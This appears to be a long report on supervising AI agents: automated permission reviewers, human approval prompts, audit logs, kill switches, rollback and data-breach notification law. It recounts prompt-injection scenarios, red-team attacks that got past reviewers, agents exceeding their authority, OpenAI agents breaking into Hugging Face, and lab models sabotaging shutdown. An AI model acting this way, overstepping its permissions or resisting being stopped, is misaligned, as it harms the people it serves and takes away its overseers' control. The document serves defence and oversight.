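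The same participants refused about 6% of the actions the task did require. If the finance manager performed like them, reviewing the $40,000 payment would be worth about $24 and cost about $17: $5 for the manager's time and about $12 for the occasional late payment. Review would still pay for itself, but the participants had an easier job than the manager. More than a third of their prompts should have been refused. The descriptions were in plain language and the unwanted purchases were visible in the prompt, so the participants didn't have to spot a false account number.

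### How an automated reviewer works

In Claude Code, actions that only read information run without review, and so do edits to files inside the current project. Most other actions go through these steps:

1. A classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It does not receive the agent's explanations or the results of its tools.
2. The classifier gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt.
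3. If the quick answer is to block, the classifier considers the same material again, this time with step-by-step reasoning, and may allow the action.
4. If it still blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue.

After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If no user is present, it ends the session.

In Anthropic's early tests, the quick first stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions and let through 6.6% of harmful ones. Adding the second stage cut wrongful blocks to 0.4% but raised the share of harmful actions let through to 17%. The figures for harmful actions come from only 52 real cases in which an agent had exceeded its instructions, so the true rate with both stages could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified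 the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar reviewer in Codex. It examines only requests to act outside the agent's sandbox. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and the reviewer approved 713 of the other 720. After four of the seven refusals, the agent found a safer alternative. Three cases reached a person, compared with 720 under manual approval. The reviewer caught 90.3% of artificial examples in which agents exceeded their instructions.

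According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, Codex interrupts the agent after the automated reviewer refuses three actions in a row or ten in the last fifty reviews. The user can override a refusal, but only for one retry of that exact action. The reviewer checks the retry and may refuse it again.

The Codex reviewer also receives some of the agent's tool results, while the Claude Code classifier receives none. Withholding them keeps planted instructions away from the classifier, but also withholds facts. If the clerk asks the agent to pay the packaging supplier, a reviewer that receives only this request and the payment call cannot determine whose account number the call contains.

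People can still make bad decisions about the actions referred to them. In another part of Yan's study, a model reviewed each action first and referred all seven unauthorised ones to the participants, along with only three others. The participants approved the unauthorised actions 46% of the time.

### Limits that nobody wrote down

Outside researchers have tested these reviewers on tasks with vague instructions and found much worse results than the vendors did. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 requests, such as cancelling old computing jobs or deleting stale files. In April, 81% of the actions that exceeded the user's authority went ahead. Many were project-file edits, which the reviewer never examined. The researchers warn against comparing their figure with Anthropic's 17% because they deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets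 side by side.

In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran the same tasks in November on newer versions of three products. The reviewers approved between 54% and 93% of the out-of-scope actions. Switching to a stronger model did not help Codex or Alibaba's Qwen Code. It appeared to help Claude Code, but only because the stronger model refused to give a verdict in the second stage, which the product treats as a block.

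Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. For example, a user asked the agent to delete old files without mentioning that colleagues' files were off limits. Yang and colleagues then added one sentence to each request stating whose items the agent could touch and where, and gave the reviewers the same actions again.

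| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved, before and after | Permitted actions blocked, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% and 8% | 42% and 2% |
| Codex | 92% and 20–26% | 10% and 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% and 20% | 29% and 2% |

The reviewer's failure to enforce a rule that nobody gave it is understandable, although a careful colleague might have asked. Both kinds of error fell when the rules were added, which suggests that the missing rule was the main problem. But Yang and colleagues took each added sentence from the benchmark's answer key, so the rules were complete and correct. Rules written by a clerk would often be incomplete and incorrect.

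Some errors remained even with the rule in place. In one run, Codex's reviewer rated 30 actions as poorly authorised and of medium risk, but approved 16 of them, usually because the damage seemed small or reversible. A lack of authority should be enough to block a payment, however small.

### From approving actions to interrupting them

Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy shows how people supervised Claude Code before auto mode became the default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among users with around 10 sessions. A turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping.

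Anthropic interprets this as experienced users switching from checking each step to intervening when something goes wrong. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is more skeptical, pointing out that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Part of the rise in interruptions may simply result from users no longer approving each step, because someone who does can refuse at the prompt and seldom needs to interrupt. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have differed from other users from the start.

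Users also interrupt agents for reasons other than catching a harmful action. In Anthropic's sample, users made 32% of interruptions to supply missing technical information or corrections, and 17% because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. The study did not measure how many harmful actions the users missed.

Among customers who built their own agents on Claude, humans were involved in some way in 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks and 67% for complex ones. Claude Code partly compensated for this drop by stopping to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic cautions that Claude Code may not have asked at the right moments.

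Interrupting an agent works well when its task takes an hour and leaves a draft to inspect. It is much less useful with the invoice agent, which can send $40,000 in a single call before anyone starts reading its report.

### Objections to automated review

Willison accepts that an automated reviewer is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but points out that auto mode would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands. Anthropic can reply that the testers let through 86%. That is a strong answer if the number of dangerous attempts stays the same, but it may rise, because one purpose of auto mode is to let agents work longer without interruption. If there were about eight times as many dangerous attempts, as many would get through as before.

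Willison worries more that an attacker could manipulate the agent without the reviewer recognising it. He imagines a software package whose instructions include downloading some model files before running the tests. The download command looks ordinary, but the program it fetches steals data. Hiding the instructions from the classifier does not help, because the harmful code is in the downloaded program, which the classifier has not read either. Under Anthropic's default rules, the classifier is supposed to block code from sources the agent has no reason to trust, which might stop this command. Willison doubts that any version of auto mode could reliably protect against such an attack, and still prefers to limit what agents can reach.

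The vendors concede part of this. Trębacz and colleagues report that OpenAI's testers misled its automated reviewer into approving commands, and say that such systems should not be treated as a guarantee. Anthropic hired the safety company Apollo Research to attack auto mode, then strengthened the classifier. The share of attacks that got through fell from 12% to 7% across a combination of previously seen and unseen attacks.

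Another objection is that the evidence comes from a company with a product to promote. Anthropic commissioned the study of testers, built the reviewer and benefits when agents run for longer. It reports that business customers who use auto mode produce about 25% more proposed code changes. Willison wants more independent confirmation. Ji and Yang ran independent tests and found serious weaknesses on vague requests, but they did not give the same requests to people. Nobody outside the company has yet repeated the most important comparison, between a person and an automated reviewer looking at the same dangerous actions.

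Even if the figures are right, they compare software with people who had little reason to concentrate. Anthropic's engineers write that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully checks every action, and the company still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems. The invoice company's $40,000 payment is closer to such a change than to a programmer's hundredth command of the day. An automated reviewer could sensibly screen the payment first, but its approval should not replace the finance manager's.

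### Making human review count

The simplest improvement is to ask for approval less often. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) uses modelling to show that a system that sends its reviewer five hundred actions a day can be less safe than one that sends five, because the reviewer stops paying attention. A company that sends fewer actions has to choose carefully which ones to send. In simulations reported in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026), asking for approval when untrusted data had influenced an otherwise permitted action cut the success rate of one kind of attack from 23.1% to 8.7%, but produced about one prompt for every two ordinary tasks. Simulated fatigue reduced the benefit.

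Letting people write their own rules does not reliably help. A third group in Yan's study chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which postponed the decision. They saw an average of 10.9 prompts, compared with 18 for the people who approved every action, but blocked only about 40% of the unauthorised actions. OpenAI advises adjusting the sandbox first, so that routine work never needs a prompt. The invoice company's standing rule for small payments also avoids prompts for routine work.

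People also seem to examine plans more closely than single steps. Users rejected 39% of plans, although this does not show that they catch danger, since they may reject a plan because they prefer another approach. A plan also lets the finance manager judge the whole task at once. Approving "Pay these 14 invoices to the accounts on record and change no supplier details" takes one decision instead of fourteen, and code can then block anything outside the plan.

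Yang and colleagues' results support writing such limits down in advance. When their three agents repeated all 128 tasks with the added sentence, none proposed an out-of-scope action. Claude Code reached the right final result in 94% of tasks, up from 25%, and Codex in 99%, up from 34%.

The facts in an approval prompt should come from the tool call and the company's records, never from the agent's description. Kodathala and colleagues tested this with 15 language models as approvers. In one example, an agent that was supposed to email a report to the user's boss secretly added another recipient. All 15 models approved the email when they saw the agent's description but refused it when ordinary code had built the prompt from the actual call. Across the full test, the share of attacks caught rose from 30% to 98%, although the models also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks.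 The experiment had no human participants, so it shows that the code-built prompt contains the necessary information, but not whether a busy manager would read it.

For the invoice payment, the prompt could look like this.

| Field | What the finance manager sees |
|---|---|
| Payment | $40,000 to the packaging supplier, on Friday |
| Account | Ends in 4471, taken from an email received today |
| Account on record | Ends in 2093, used for 31 earlier payments |
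| Purchase order | Amount matches |
| Phone check | Not done |
| Cancellation | Possible until Thursday evening |

The last line follows a suggestion in *Let the Agent Do It?* that prompts should show whether an action is recoverable. The second and third lines are the ones that could stop the fraud. The prompt omits the agent's own account of the payment.

A second approver helps only if they catch what the first one misses. If two tired reviewers each caught 13.6% of harmful actions independently, together they would catch about 25%. In practice, reviewers who look at the same prompt tend to miss the same things. In Anthropic's study, auto mode let through 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers caught 6 of those, or 5%. Adding every tester's judgement to the software's would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

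The two approvers should therefore check different things. A member of the accounts team can phone the supplier about the account while the finance manager decides whether the company owes the money. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) adds that reviewers need enough expertise to judge the work, should rotate between tasks, and should not benefit from the approval.

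## Monitoring, stopping and undoing agent actions

Some harmful actions will get past the permissions, the automated checks and the finance manager. The invoice company then has to work out what happened, stop the agent and recover what it can.

### One fraud in three logs

Suppose the company still uses its original agent, which can both change bank details and make payments, and the $40,000 fraud succeeds. Three systems each record part of the fraud.

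| System | Entry in its log | What the entry leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Email host | 09:02, invoice agent opened message 8812 | What the agent did next |
| Accounts system | 09:03, invoice agent changed supplier 311's account number | Where the new number came from |
| Bank | 09:07, company's payment login scheduled $40,000 for Friday | Which person or program asked for it |

Every entry is accurate and looks like ordinary work. An investigator could guess from the times that the three entries belong together, but the guess is much weaker if the agent was handling forty emails at once, the clocks differ by a few minutes, or several programs share the bank login. Splitting the work among agents makes the entries even harder to link, because the names in the logs then differ too. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that fragmented logs can hide which of several agents caused a wrong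 payment, and that tools may act in parts of the system that no one monitors.

The company can connect the entries by giving each task an identifier and attaching it to every record the task produces, including those of any sub-agents. For each action, it should record:

- what the agent had read, and the source, such as the message number and the sender's verified address
- the exact tool call
- the identity and token the agent used, and the person it was acting for
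- who approved the action, or which standing rule allowed it (AWS also wants the reviewer's reasons and the time)
- the effect, as the receiving system reported it, such as the bank's payment reference

The effect of a tool call needs its own log entry because the call only requests an action. A payment call that returns an error may still have transferred the money.

These records would show that the fraudster's email was in the agent's context when the agent changed the account number, but they would not quite prove that the email caused the change. Investigators can test that by rerunning the task several times with the email and several times without it, since an agent may act differently on identical prompts.

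To protect this evidence, the Australian Signals Directorate recommends running agents where they have no write access to logs. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of how agent systems record their work, found that many systems log sources or tool calls, but that tracking across agents is limited. None of the system descriptions it reviewed established that outsiders could detect tampering. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) argues that no agent system can be accountable without auditability, and lists the integrity of evidence as one of auditability's five dimensions.

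### The containment calculation

The harm an agent does before anyone contains it is roughly

H ≈ r × (D + S)

where *r* is the rate of harmful actions, *D* is the time until somebody detects the problem, and *S* is the time from detection until the actions stop.

Suppose a manipulated agent exports 200 supplier records a minute to a stranger. If detecting the export takes ten minutes and stopping it takes another five, the agent exposes 3,000 records. If the two steps take a day in total, it exposes 288,000.

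Cutting the stopping time from five minutes to one would save 800 records in either case. That is more than a quarter of the loss in the first case but only about 0.3% in the second. A company that finds problems in a daily report should therefore improve detection before it buys a faster off switch. Limiting *r* to 20 records a minute would cut the loss by 90% in both cases.

The formula assumes a steady rate, but that assumption eventually fails. If the company holds only 50,000 records, the agent will have exported them all after 250 minutes. The formula also works better for a stream of small harms than for a single large payment.

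Software can shorten both delays. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, cites a study in which a simple monitor detected 94.7% of violations, on average 3.7 steps before they happened. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends automatically restricting an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly, so that the restriction doesn't have to wait for a person. The main drawback is false alarms. The invoice company could limit the disruption they cause by having an alarm remove only the agent's access to the bank, so the agent can keep reading invoices until someone investigates.

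### Detection delay in the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI took about a week to notice that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face in July 2026. The agents acted autonomously during an internal evaluation, and manipulated input did not cause the break-in (Stimson, 2026, *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*).

The intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July, and the companies first communicated about it around 20 July, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's Norwegian summary of a *Reuters* story. Perez says OpenAI traced the intrusion to its agents four days after Hugging Face stopped it. The accounts are roughly compatible, since four days after 13 July is nearly a week after the intrusion began.

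OpenAI's delay did not prolong the intrusion because Hugging Face had already contained it. The invoice company could not count on its suppliers to contain a leak, because a supplier whose records leak may have no way to notice.

*OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several earlier warning signs. More data would therefore not necessarily have helped. An alert shortens *D* only if somebody reads and understands it.

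### Ways to stop an agent

Perez identifies six places to halt a running agent, ranging from the model and its tool connections to the hardware and power supply. Different firms often control these places, and stopping the agent at one can leave its work running elsewhere. The invoice company can take four practical measures.

| Measure | What it prevents | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| Pause the agent | New steps | Tool calls in progress, and payments the bank has accepted |
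| Revoke its tokens | New requests that use those tokens | Work already accepted, and tokens passed to other agents |
| Block a tool | Calls through that tool | The same action through another tool |
| Halt the agents it started | Their new steps | Messages in transit, and any agent missing from the list |

A pause should act on the software around the model, because asking the model to stop is unreliable. In laboratory trials that Perez reviews, some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task. The situations were artificial and the models, such as GPT-5 and Grok 4, are no longer the newest, but a control in the surrounding software does not depend on the model's cooperation.

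*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a guide to building the software around an agent, compares checking for a stop command once per step with checking before every tool call and every new request. The first requires fewer checks but can let a tool call run after the stop command. A stop must also close any open approval prompts. Otherwise the finance manager could click "approve" at 11:00 and release a payment from an agent that a clerk had stopped ten minutes earlier.

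Revoking a token takes effect quickly if every system checks with the issuer before accepting it, but each action is then delayed by a network call. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) describes this delay as acceptable in most cases. As an alternative, it describes a token that expires after, say, five minutes and that the agent cannot renew after revocation. At 200 records a minute, an agent with a fresh token could still export 1,000 records before it expires. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) suggests limiting the number of operations as well. If each operation exports one record, a token good for 100 operations exposes at most 100 records, however late the revocation arrives.

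The same paper calls revocation along a chain of agents largely unsolved. If systems accept tokens without checking with the issuer, tokens that the first agent has passed on may still work after its own access is cancelled. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes that revoking one agent's authority should invalidate every credential derived from it, but each system that accepts those credentials would still need to support this.

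Even that may be too late to stop work another system has already accepted. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives the example of an operator who cancels a task, revokes its token and sees the program exit, while a message the agent sent earlier waits in a queue. A remote agent can still pick up the message and act on it. Shutting down the remote agent would prevent this, but would also stop any legitimate work it was doing for others.

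Zhu and Wang propose a "fence" at the receiving system, which refuses further actions that rely on the cancelled authority and leaves other work alone. In their tests, an action that was already scheduled took effect in three runs without a fence, and the fence rejected it in the runs that had one. The tests used no outside providers, and the invoice company cannot install a fence at its bank, but it can ask the bank for a list of pending payments and cancel them one by one. Where a service offers no way to check, Zhu and Wang would record the outcome as indeterminate, even after a long silence.

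### Who may stop it and who may restart it

Many more people should be allowed to stop an agent than to restart it. At the invoice company, a mistaken pause would delay some paperwork, so any clerk in the accounts department could have a pause button. Stopping an agent that runs a live service could do more harm, so it would require a trained person on duty.

The person giving the order still has to prove who they are. Perez describes a documented case in which a stranger changed his display name to match the owner's and told an agent to shut itself down. The agent did so, and also deleted its files and gave the stranger its administrator privileges. A pause button behind the company's normal login avoids this because an email can't trigger it.

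Perez surveyed forty laws, policies and other instruments that govern AI. Seven contained binding requirements about stopping, and none fully explained when operation may resume. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to halt in a "safe state" but does not define that term. Perez also had two language models classify about 1,400 reported AI incidents. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 he kept, nobody stopped the system. Where the system was an agent, what was missing was mostly a technical way to stop it. A database of reported harm probably contains few systems that somebody stopped in time, so the true share of systems that nobody stopped may be lower.

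Before a restart, the invoice company should take these steps:

1. Find the email or other input that led to the harmful action, and remove anything the agent saved because of it.
2. Check every unfinished action against the bank's records and the company's own.
3. Issue new credentials and confirm that the old ones fail. NVIDIA's OpenShell, software for running agents in sandboxes, does this automatically when a sandbox restarts, according to *Law at the Speed of AI*.
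4. Have the finance manager and the IT administrator both agree to the restart.

If nobody can find the cause, the agent could resume with read-only access. Neither the agent nor the clerk who wants the work finished should decide whether to restart. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a system that generates safety tests for agents, marks an agent as unsafe if it resumes without clearance, or if it acknowledges a stop but keeps working. To pass, the agent must hold or cancel queued operations, save its place and wait for explicit permission.

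### Stopping halfway through a transaction

If someone stops an agent after it pays an invoice but before it marks the invoice as paid, the invoice will still look unpaid. The agent may then pay it again after a restart.

The company can prevent this by giving each payment a unique reference and having the payment system reject a second payment with the same reference. It also helps to tell the model accurately how it was interrupted. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* recommends different messages for a tool call that "did not run" and one that "did not finish", because a model that receives no explanation has to guess what happened. An agent that reads "did not finish" should check with the bank before trying again.

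When an agent is slow or confused, it is sensible to let it finish the current step before stopping, since this would avoid many half-completed transactions. But the company should stop the step immediately, and repair the records afterwards, if it is a payment to a fraudster or an export of 200 records a minute.

### Rollback, compensation and permanent effects

Rollback restores an earlier state, such as when a clerk changes a supplier's account number back to the old one. A compensating action is a new action that offsets the original, such as a refund, and both actions stay in the records. Some effects can be neither reversed nor offset. If the agent emails supplier records to a stranger, the company can ask the stranger to delete them, but it can't make the stranger forget what they read, and it can't prove that no copy exists.

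| Action by the agent | Best remedy | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Saves a false fact in its memory | Delete it | Decisions the agent based on it |
| Changes a supplier's account number | Restore the old number | Payments sent in the meantime |
| Schedules a payment for Friday | Cancel it before the bank's deadline | Usually nothing |
| Sends a payment | Ask for its return | The loss, if the recipient has moved the money |
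| Sends records to a stranger | Ask for their deletion | The disclosure |

Few agents in the research literature can undo their work. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting memory, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27. Even fewer included a way to reverse outside effects such as payments.

For tasks with several steps, developers have adapted the "saga" pattern, which Garcia-Molina and Salem introduced for databases in 1987. It pairs each step with a second step that compensates for it. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) applies this to agents by keeping a log of completed actions. After a failure, the software first retries or looks for an alternative. If neither works, it goes through the log and undoes dependent actions before the ones they rely on. In the invoice fraud, it would cancel the payment and then restore the account number.

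Such a log covers only the actions its software recorded. If a second agent has used the false account number to pay another invoice, undoing the first agent's work will not recover that payment. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) lists coordination between agents as an open problem, along with side effects that nobody can compensate for.

An action can also be reversible for one party and permanent for another. In August 2026, GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* described an Australian case in which an AI assistant booking gym classes for its user removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the removal. The gym's staff could presumably restore the entry, but a customer who missed the class before then would not get it back. Before classifying an action as reversible, a company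 should ask who can reverse it and how soon.

### Holding periods

A holding period delays an action's effect so that people can cancel the action rather than undo it. *Cordon* (2026) does this for whole tasks by recording an agent's intended effects and releasing them together once the task passes its checks. Discarding unreleased effects took a median of about four milliseconds in 15 trials, and no recovery was needed because nothing had left the system.

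With a hold of length *h*, the harm becomes roughly

H ≈ r × max(0, D + C − h)

where *C* is the time needed to cancel everything still waiting. Suppose a manipulated agent schedules ten false payments a day and the company holds each for two days. If detection and cancellation take a day and a half, no money leaves. If they take five days, the payments from the first three days have gone, which makes thirty.

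Stopping the agent does not cancel payments that are already waiting, so someone has to cancel them separately. The deadline for doing so also has to be visible. *NaSh* (2025), a design for letting language models run computer commands, proposes that services include the time limit for undoing an action in their response. When one request sets off several actions, the earliest limit applies. If the bank allows cancellation until Thursday evening, the invoice company has until then to stop the $40,000 payment, even though it could correct its own records weeks later.

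The company can also hold outgoing emails in the same way. If the agent leaks its 200 records a minute by email, a 30-minute hold prevents the loss of all 3,000 records when the company detects the leak and cancels the messages within 15 minutes. If detection and cancellation take a day, the hold saves only the last 6,000 of 288,000 records.

Holds cause little disruption for supplier invoices but more for email, where a supplier may be waiting for an answer. The company could hold only emails that have attachments or go to new addresses. Holds are impractical for most web requests because the agent needs the reply before it can continue. For those requests, the company has to rely on its limits on outbound connections.

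## Legal deadlines for notification after data exposure

If the invoice agent emails a file of supplier contacts to a stranger, the company can't get the file back, but it can warn the people whose details are in it. Data exposure is unauthorized access to or disclosure of data, even if nobody is known to have misused it. Many laws require somebody to report it within a set period, called the notification clock. Each law defines the event that starts the clock, which may come weeks after the exposure.

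### The parts of a notification rule

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the main duty to notify falls on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. The controller reports to its national data protection authority. A processor, which handles data on the controller's behalf, reports to the controller.

The duty to notify arises from a "personal data breach", which is a breach of security that leads to the loss, alteration or unauthorised disclosure of personal data, or to unauthorised access to it. The controller must report the breach unless it is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk.

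A controller must report a breach without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of it. The 72 hours are an outer limit, so a controller that has the facts after five hours should not wait until the third day. A report made after 72 hours must give reasons for the delay.

The first report must describe:

- what happened, with the approximate number of people and records where possible
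- whom the authority can contact
- the likely consequences
- what the controller has done or plans to do about them

If some of this is still unknown, the controller can send it later in stages.

Telling the people affected is a separate duty with a higher threshold. Wyrick Robbins' *5 key takeaways from the EDPB's final guidelines* explains that the controller has to tell them only when the breach is likely to result in a high risk to them. The controller must do so without undue delay, but there is no set limit in hours. The duty may not apply if, for example, strong encryption makes the data unreadable to whoever took it.

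### From exposure to a finding of harm

Suppose the invoice company is in the EU and rents its agent from a vendor. A planted email makes the agent send out a file with 1,200 supplier contacts. Most are companies, but 300 are sole traders, listed with their home addresses and bank account numbers.

| Event | When | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Thursday, 09:03 | The agent sends the file to a stranger |
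| Detection | Monday, 11:00 | An analyst at the vendor notices an unusual outgoing message |
| Vendor's legal awareness | Monday, 15:00 | The analyst confirms that the file left |
| Company's legal awareness | Tuesday, 10:00 | The vendor tells the company |
| Finding of serious harm | Wednesday, 16:00 | The company concludes that fraudsters could use the file against the sole traders |

A controller is legally aware of a breach once it has a reasonable degree of certainty that a security incident has compromised personal data, according to *Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR* (2023) from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities. A controller that notices something odd may first investigate for a short time to find out whether there was a breach, and the notification period does not run during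 that investigation.

Under the same guidelines, when a processor discovers a breach, the controller is considered aware of it once the processor reports it. The processor doesn't have to assess the risk first, because that is the controller's job.

Under other laws, the deadline runs from different events. Under the US securities rule, it runs from when a company decides that an incident is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important. Australia's scheme allows time to assess a suspected breach before the duty to notify begins. Under HIPAA, the US health privacy law, the deadline runs from the day a healthcare organisation knew of the breach or would have known with reasonable diligence. A hospital that ignored obvious warnings for a month could therefore lose half of its 60-day notification period.

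### General notification rules

The rules below apply whether a person, an ordinary program or an AI agent caused the incident.

| Rule | Who reports | To whom | Time limit | In effect since |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 33 and 34 | Controller | Data protection authority, and people at high risk | Authority: 72 hours after awareness. People: without undue delay | May 2018 |
| GDPR, Article 33(2) | Processor | Controller | Without undue delay after awareness | May 2018 |
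| NIS2 Directive, Article 23 | Organisations in listed sectors, such as energy, health and digital services | National cyber response team or authority | Early warning 24 hours after awareness, fuller notice at 72 hours, final report a month after that notice | October 2024, through national laws |
| Cyber Resilience Act, Article 14 | Makers of software and connected devices | National cyber response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA | Early warning 24 hours after awareness, fuller notice at 72 hours, final report later | 11 September 2026 |
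| US securities rule, Form 8-K, Item 1.05 | Companies that file current reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission | The public, through a filing | Four business days after finding the incident material | December 2023, or June 2024 for smaller companies |
| HIPAA Breach Notification Rule | Healthcare providers and health insurers | Patients and the US health department, and sometimes the media | At most 60 days after discovery. Breaches affecting fewer than 500 people can go to the department in a yearly report | September 2009 |
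| Australia's Notifiable Data Breaches scheme | Organisations that the Privacy Act covers | Information Commissioner and people at risk of serious harm | Up to 30 days to assess a suspicion, then as soon as practicable | February 2018 |

NIS2 covers "significant" incidents, whether or not they involve personal data. An incident is significant if it causes or could cause severe disruption or financial loss to the organisation, or considerable damage to others. The early warning is brief and mainly states whether the incident may have been deliberate and whether it could affect other countries. Several EU states were late in passing the national laws implementing the directive.

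The Cyber Resilience Act requires a product's maker to report severe security incidents that affect the product and any vulnerability in it that an attacker is actively exploiting. The Act defines a vulnerability broadly, as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit, so susceptibility to planted instructions could qualify. If it does, a maker might have to report much the same weakness every time a new email exploits it, since no developer can yet remove it completely. The reporting duty is less than three months old, and nobody has settled this question.

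The securities rule requires a company to decide without unreasonable delay after discovering an incident whether it is material, so the company cannot put off the deadline indefinitely by not deciding. The US Attorney General can allow a delay if disclosure would endanger national security or public safety.

HIPAA presumes that an unauthorised disclosure of unprotected patient data is a reportable breach unless the organisation shows a low probability that the data was compromised. The Australian scheme requires notification only if a reasonable person would conclude that serious harm is likely. It exempts organisations that act quickly enough to prevent the harm, for example by getting a trustworthy recipient to delete the file.

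### Duties specific to AI

Newer laws place reporting duties on the developers of AI systems.

| Rule | Who reports | To whom | Time limit | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | National market surveillance authority | 15 days after awareness of a serious incident, 10 for a death, 2 for the gravest disruptions | August 2026 on paper, but see below |
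| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | The EU's AI Office | Without undue delay | 2 August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | California Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident. 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if death or serious injury is imminent | 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Developers of frontier models | New York State | 72 hours after determining that a safety incident occurred | 1 January 2027 |

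The EU did not postpone the reporting duty in Article 73 when it postponed part of the AI Act in July. But it applies only to high-risk systems, and the requirements for those now start in December 2027 at the earliest. The duty will probably have little practical effect before then.

The AI Act and SB 53 would not cover most data leaks through agents. Under the AI Act, a serious incident involves death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of legal duties that protect fundamental rights. A large leak of personal data might fall under the last category. SB 53's narrower list of critical safety incidents includes a loss of control that causes death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.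 A catastrophe here means a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

### The Digital Omnibus

On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing the GDPR's breach reporting duty as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. Controllers would have 96 hours to report a breach instead of 72. The proposal would also raise the risk threshold for reporting, which matters more than the extra day. Controllers must currently report a breach unless a risk is unlikely, but under the proposal they would report only if a high risk is likely (LexBlog, 2025). A controller that cannot tell how serious a breach is would therefore have to report it under the current rule but not under the proposed one.

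The higher threshold already applies to notifying individuals. Today, controllers report moderate-risk breaches to the authority, which can order a controller to warn people if it has underestimated the danger. Under the proposal, a controller that wrongly rated a breach as moderate would tell neither the authority nor the people affected. It would still have to keep an internal record, but someone would need a reason to ask for it.

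The EU's data protection authorities are less worried. The EDPB's *Digital Omnibus*, a February 2026 announcement of a joint opinion with the European Data Protection Supervisor, backs both the higher threshold and the longer deadline. The two bodies expect the changes to reduce the burden on organisations significantly without affecting people's protection. But the same opinion strongly opposes the package's proposed redefinition of personal data. Their confidence in the notification changes seems justified when controllers assess risk correctly, but less so for a leak through an agent, because the controller may not know what else the agent sent.

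The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 and announced it in *Digital rulebook* (2026). The position keeps the 96-hour deadline, according to Diario Sabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026). A June draft, the Council's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), sets the notification threshold at high risk. It has the EDPB propose a standard form and lists of circumstances that do and do not usually create a high risk. The Commission could then adopt the form and lists by law. The lists would help companies with uncertain cases, but the EDPB would have nine months to draft them after the new rules begin to apply.

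The package would also change where companies report. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework* notes that one incident can require reports under NIS2, the GDPR and the EU's rules for financial firms. The Commission wanted a single EU entry point for all these reports. The Council prefers an entry point in each member state, plus an EU-level information point, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026).

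None of this is law yet. White reported on 22 October, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, that the Council and the European Parliament can start negotiating only after Parliament agrees its own position. Members of Parliament have a lot to settle first, as the privacy group noyb's *Ranking* (2026) covers more than 1,000 amendments on the GDPR and online privacy alone. EU leaders had asked for agreement before the end of 2026, which now looks very difficult. Until a final law applies, the notification deadline remains 72 hours.

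### The pending US rule for critical infrastructure

The United States passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in 2022, but the rule to implement it is still unfinished. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published a proposed rule in April 2024, missed an October 2025 deadline to complete it, and sent a final draft to the White House for review on 1 October 2026. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the draft was still pending on 10 November. For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA.

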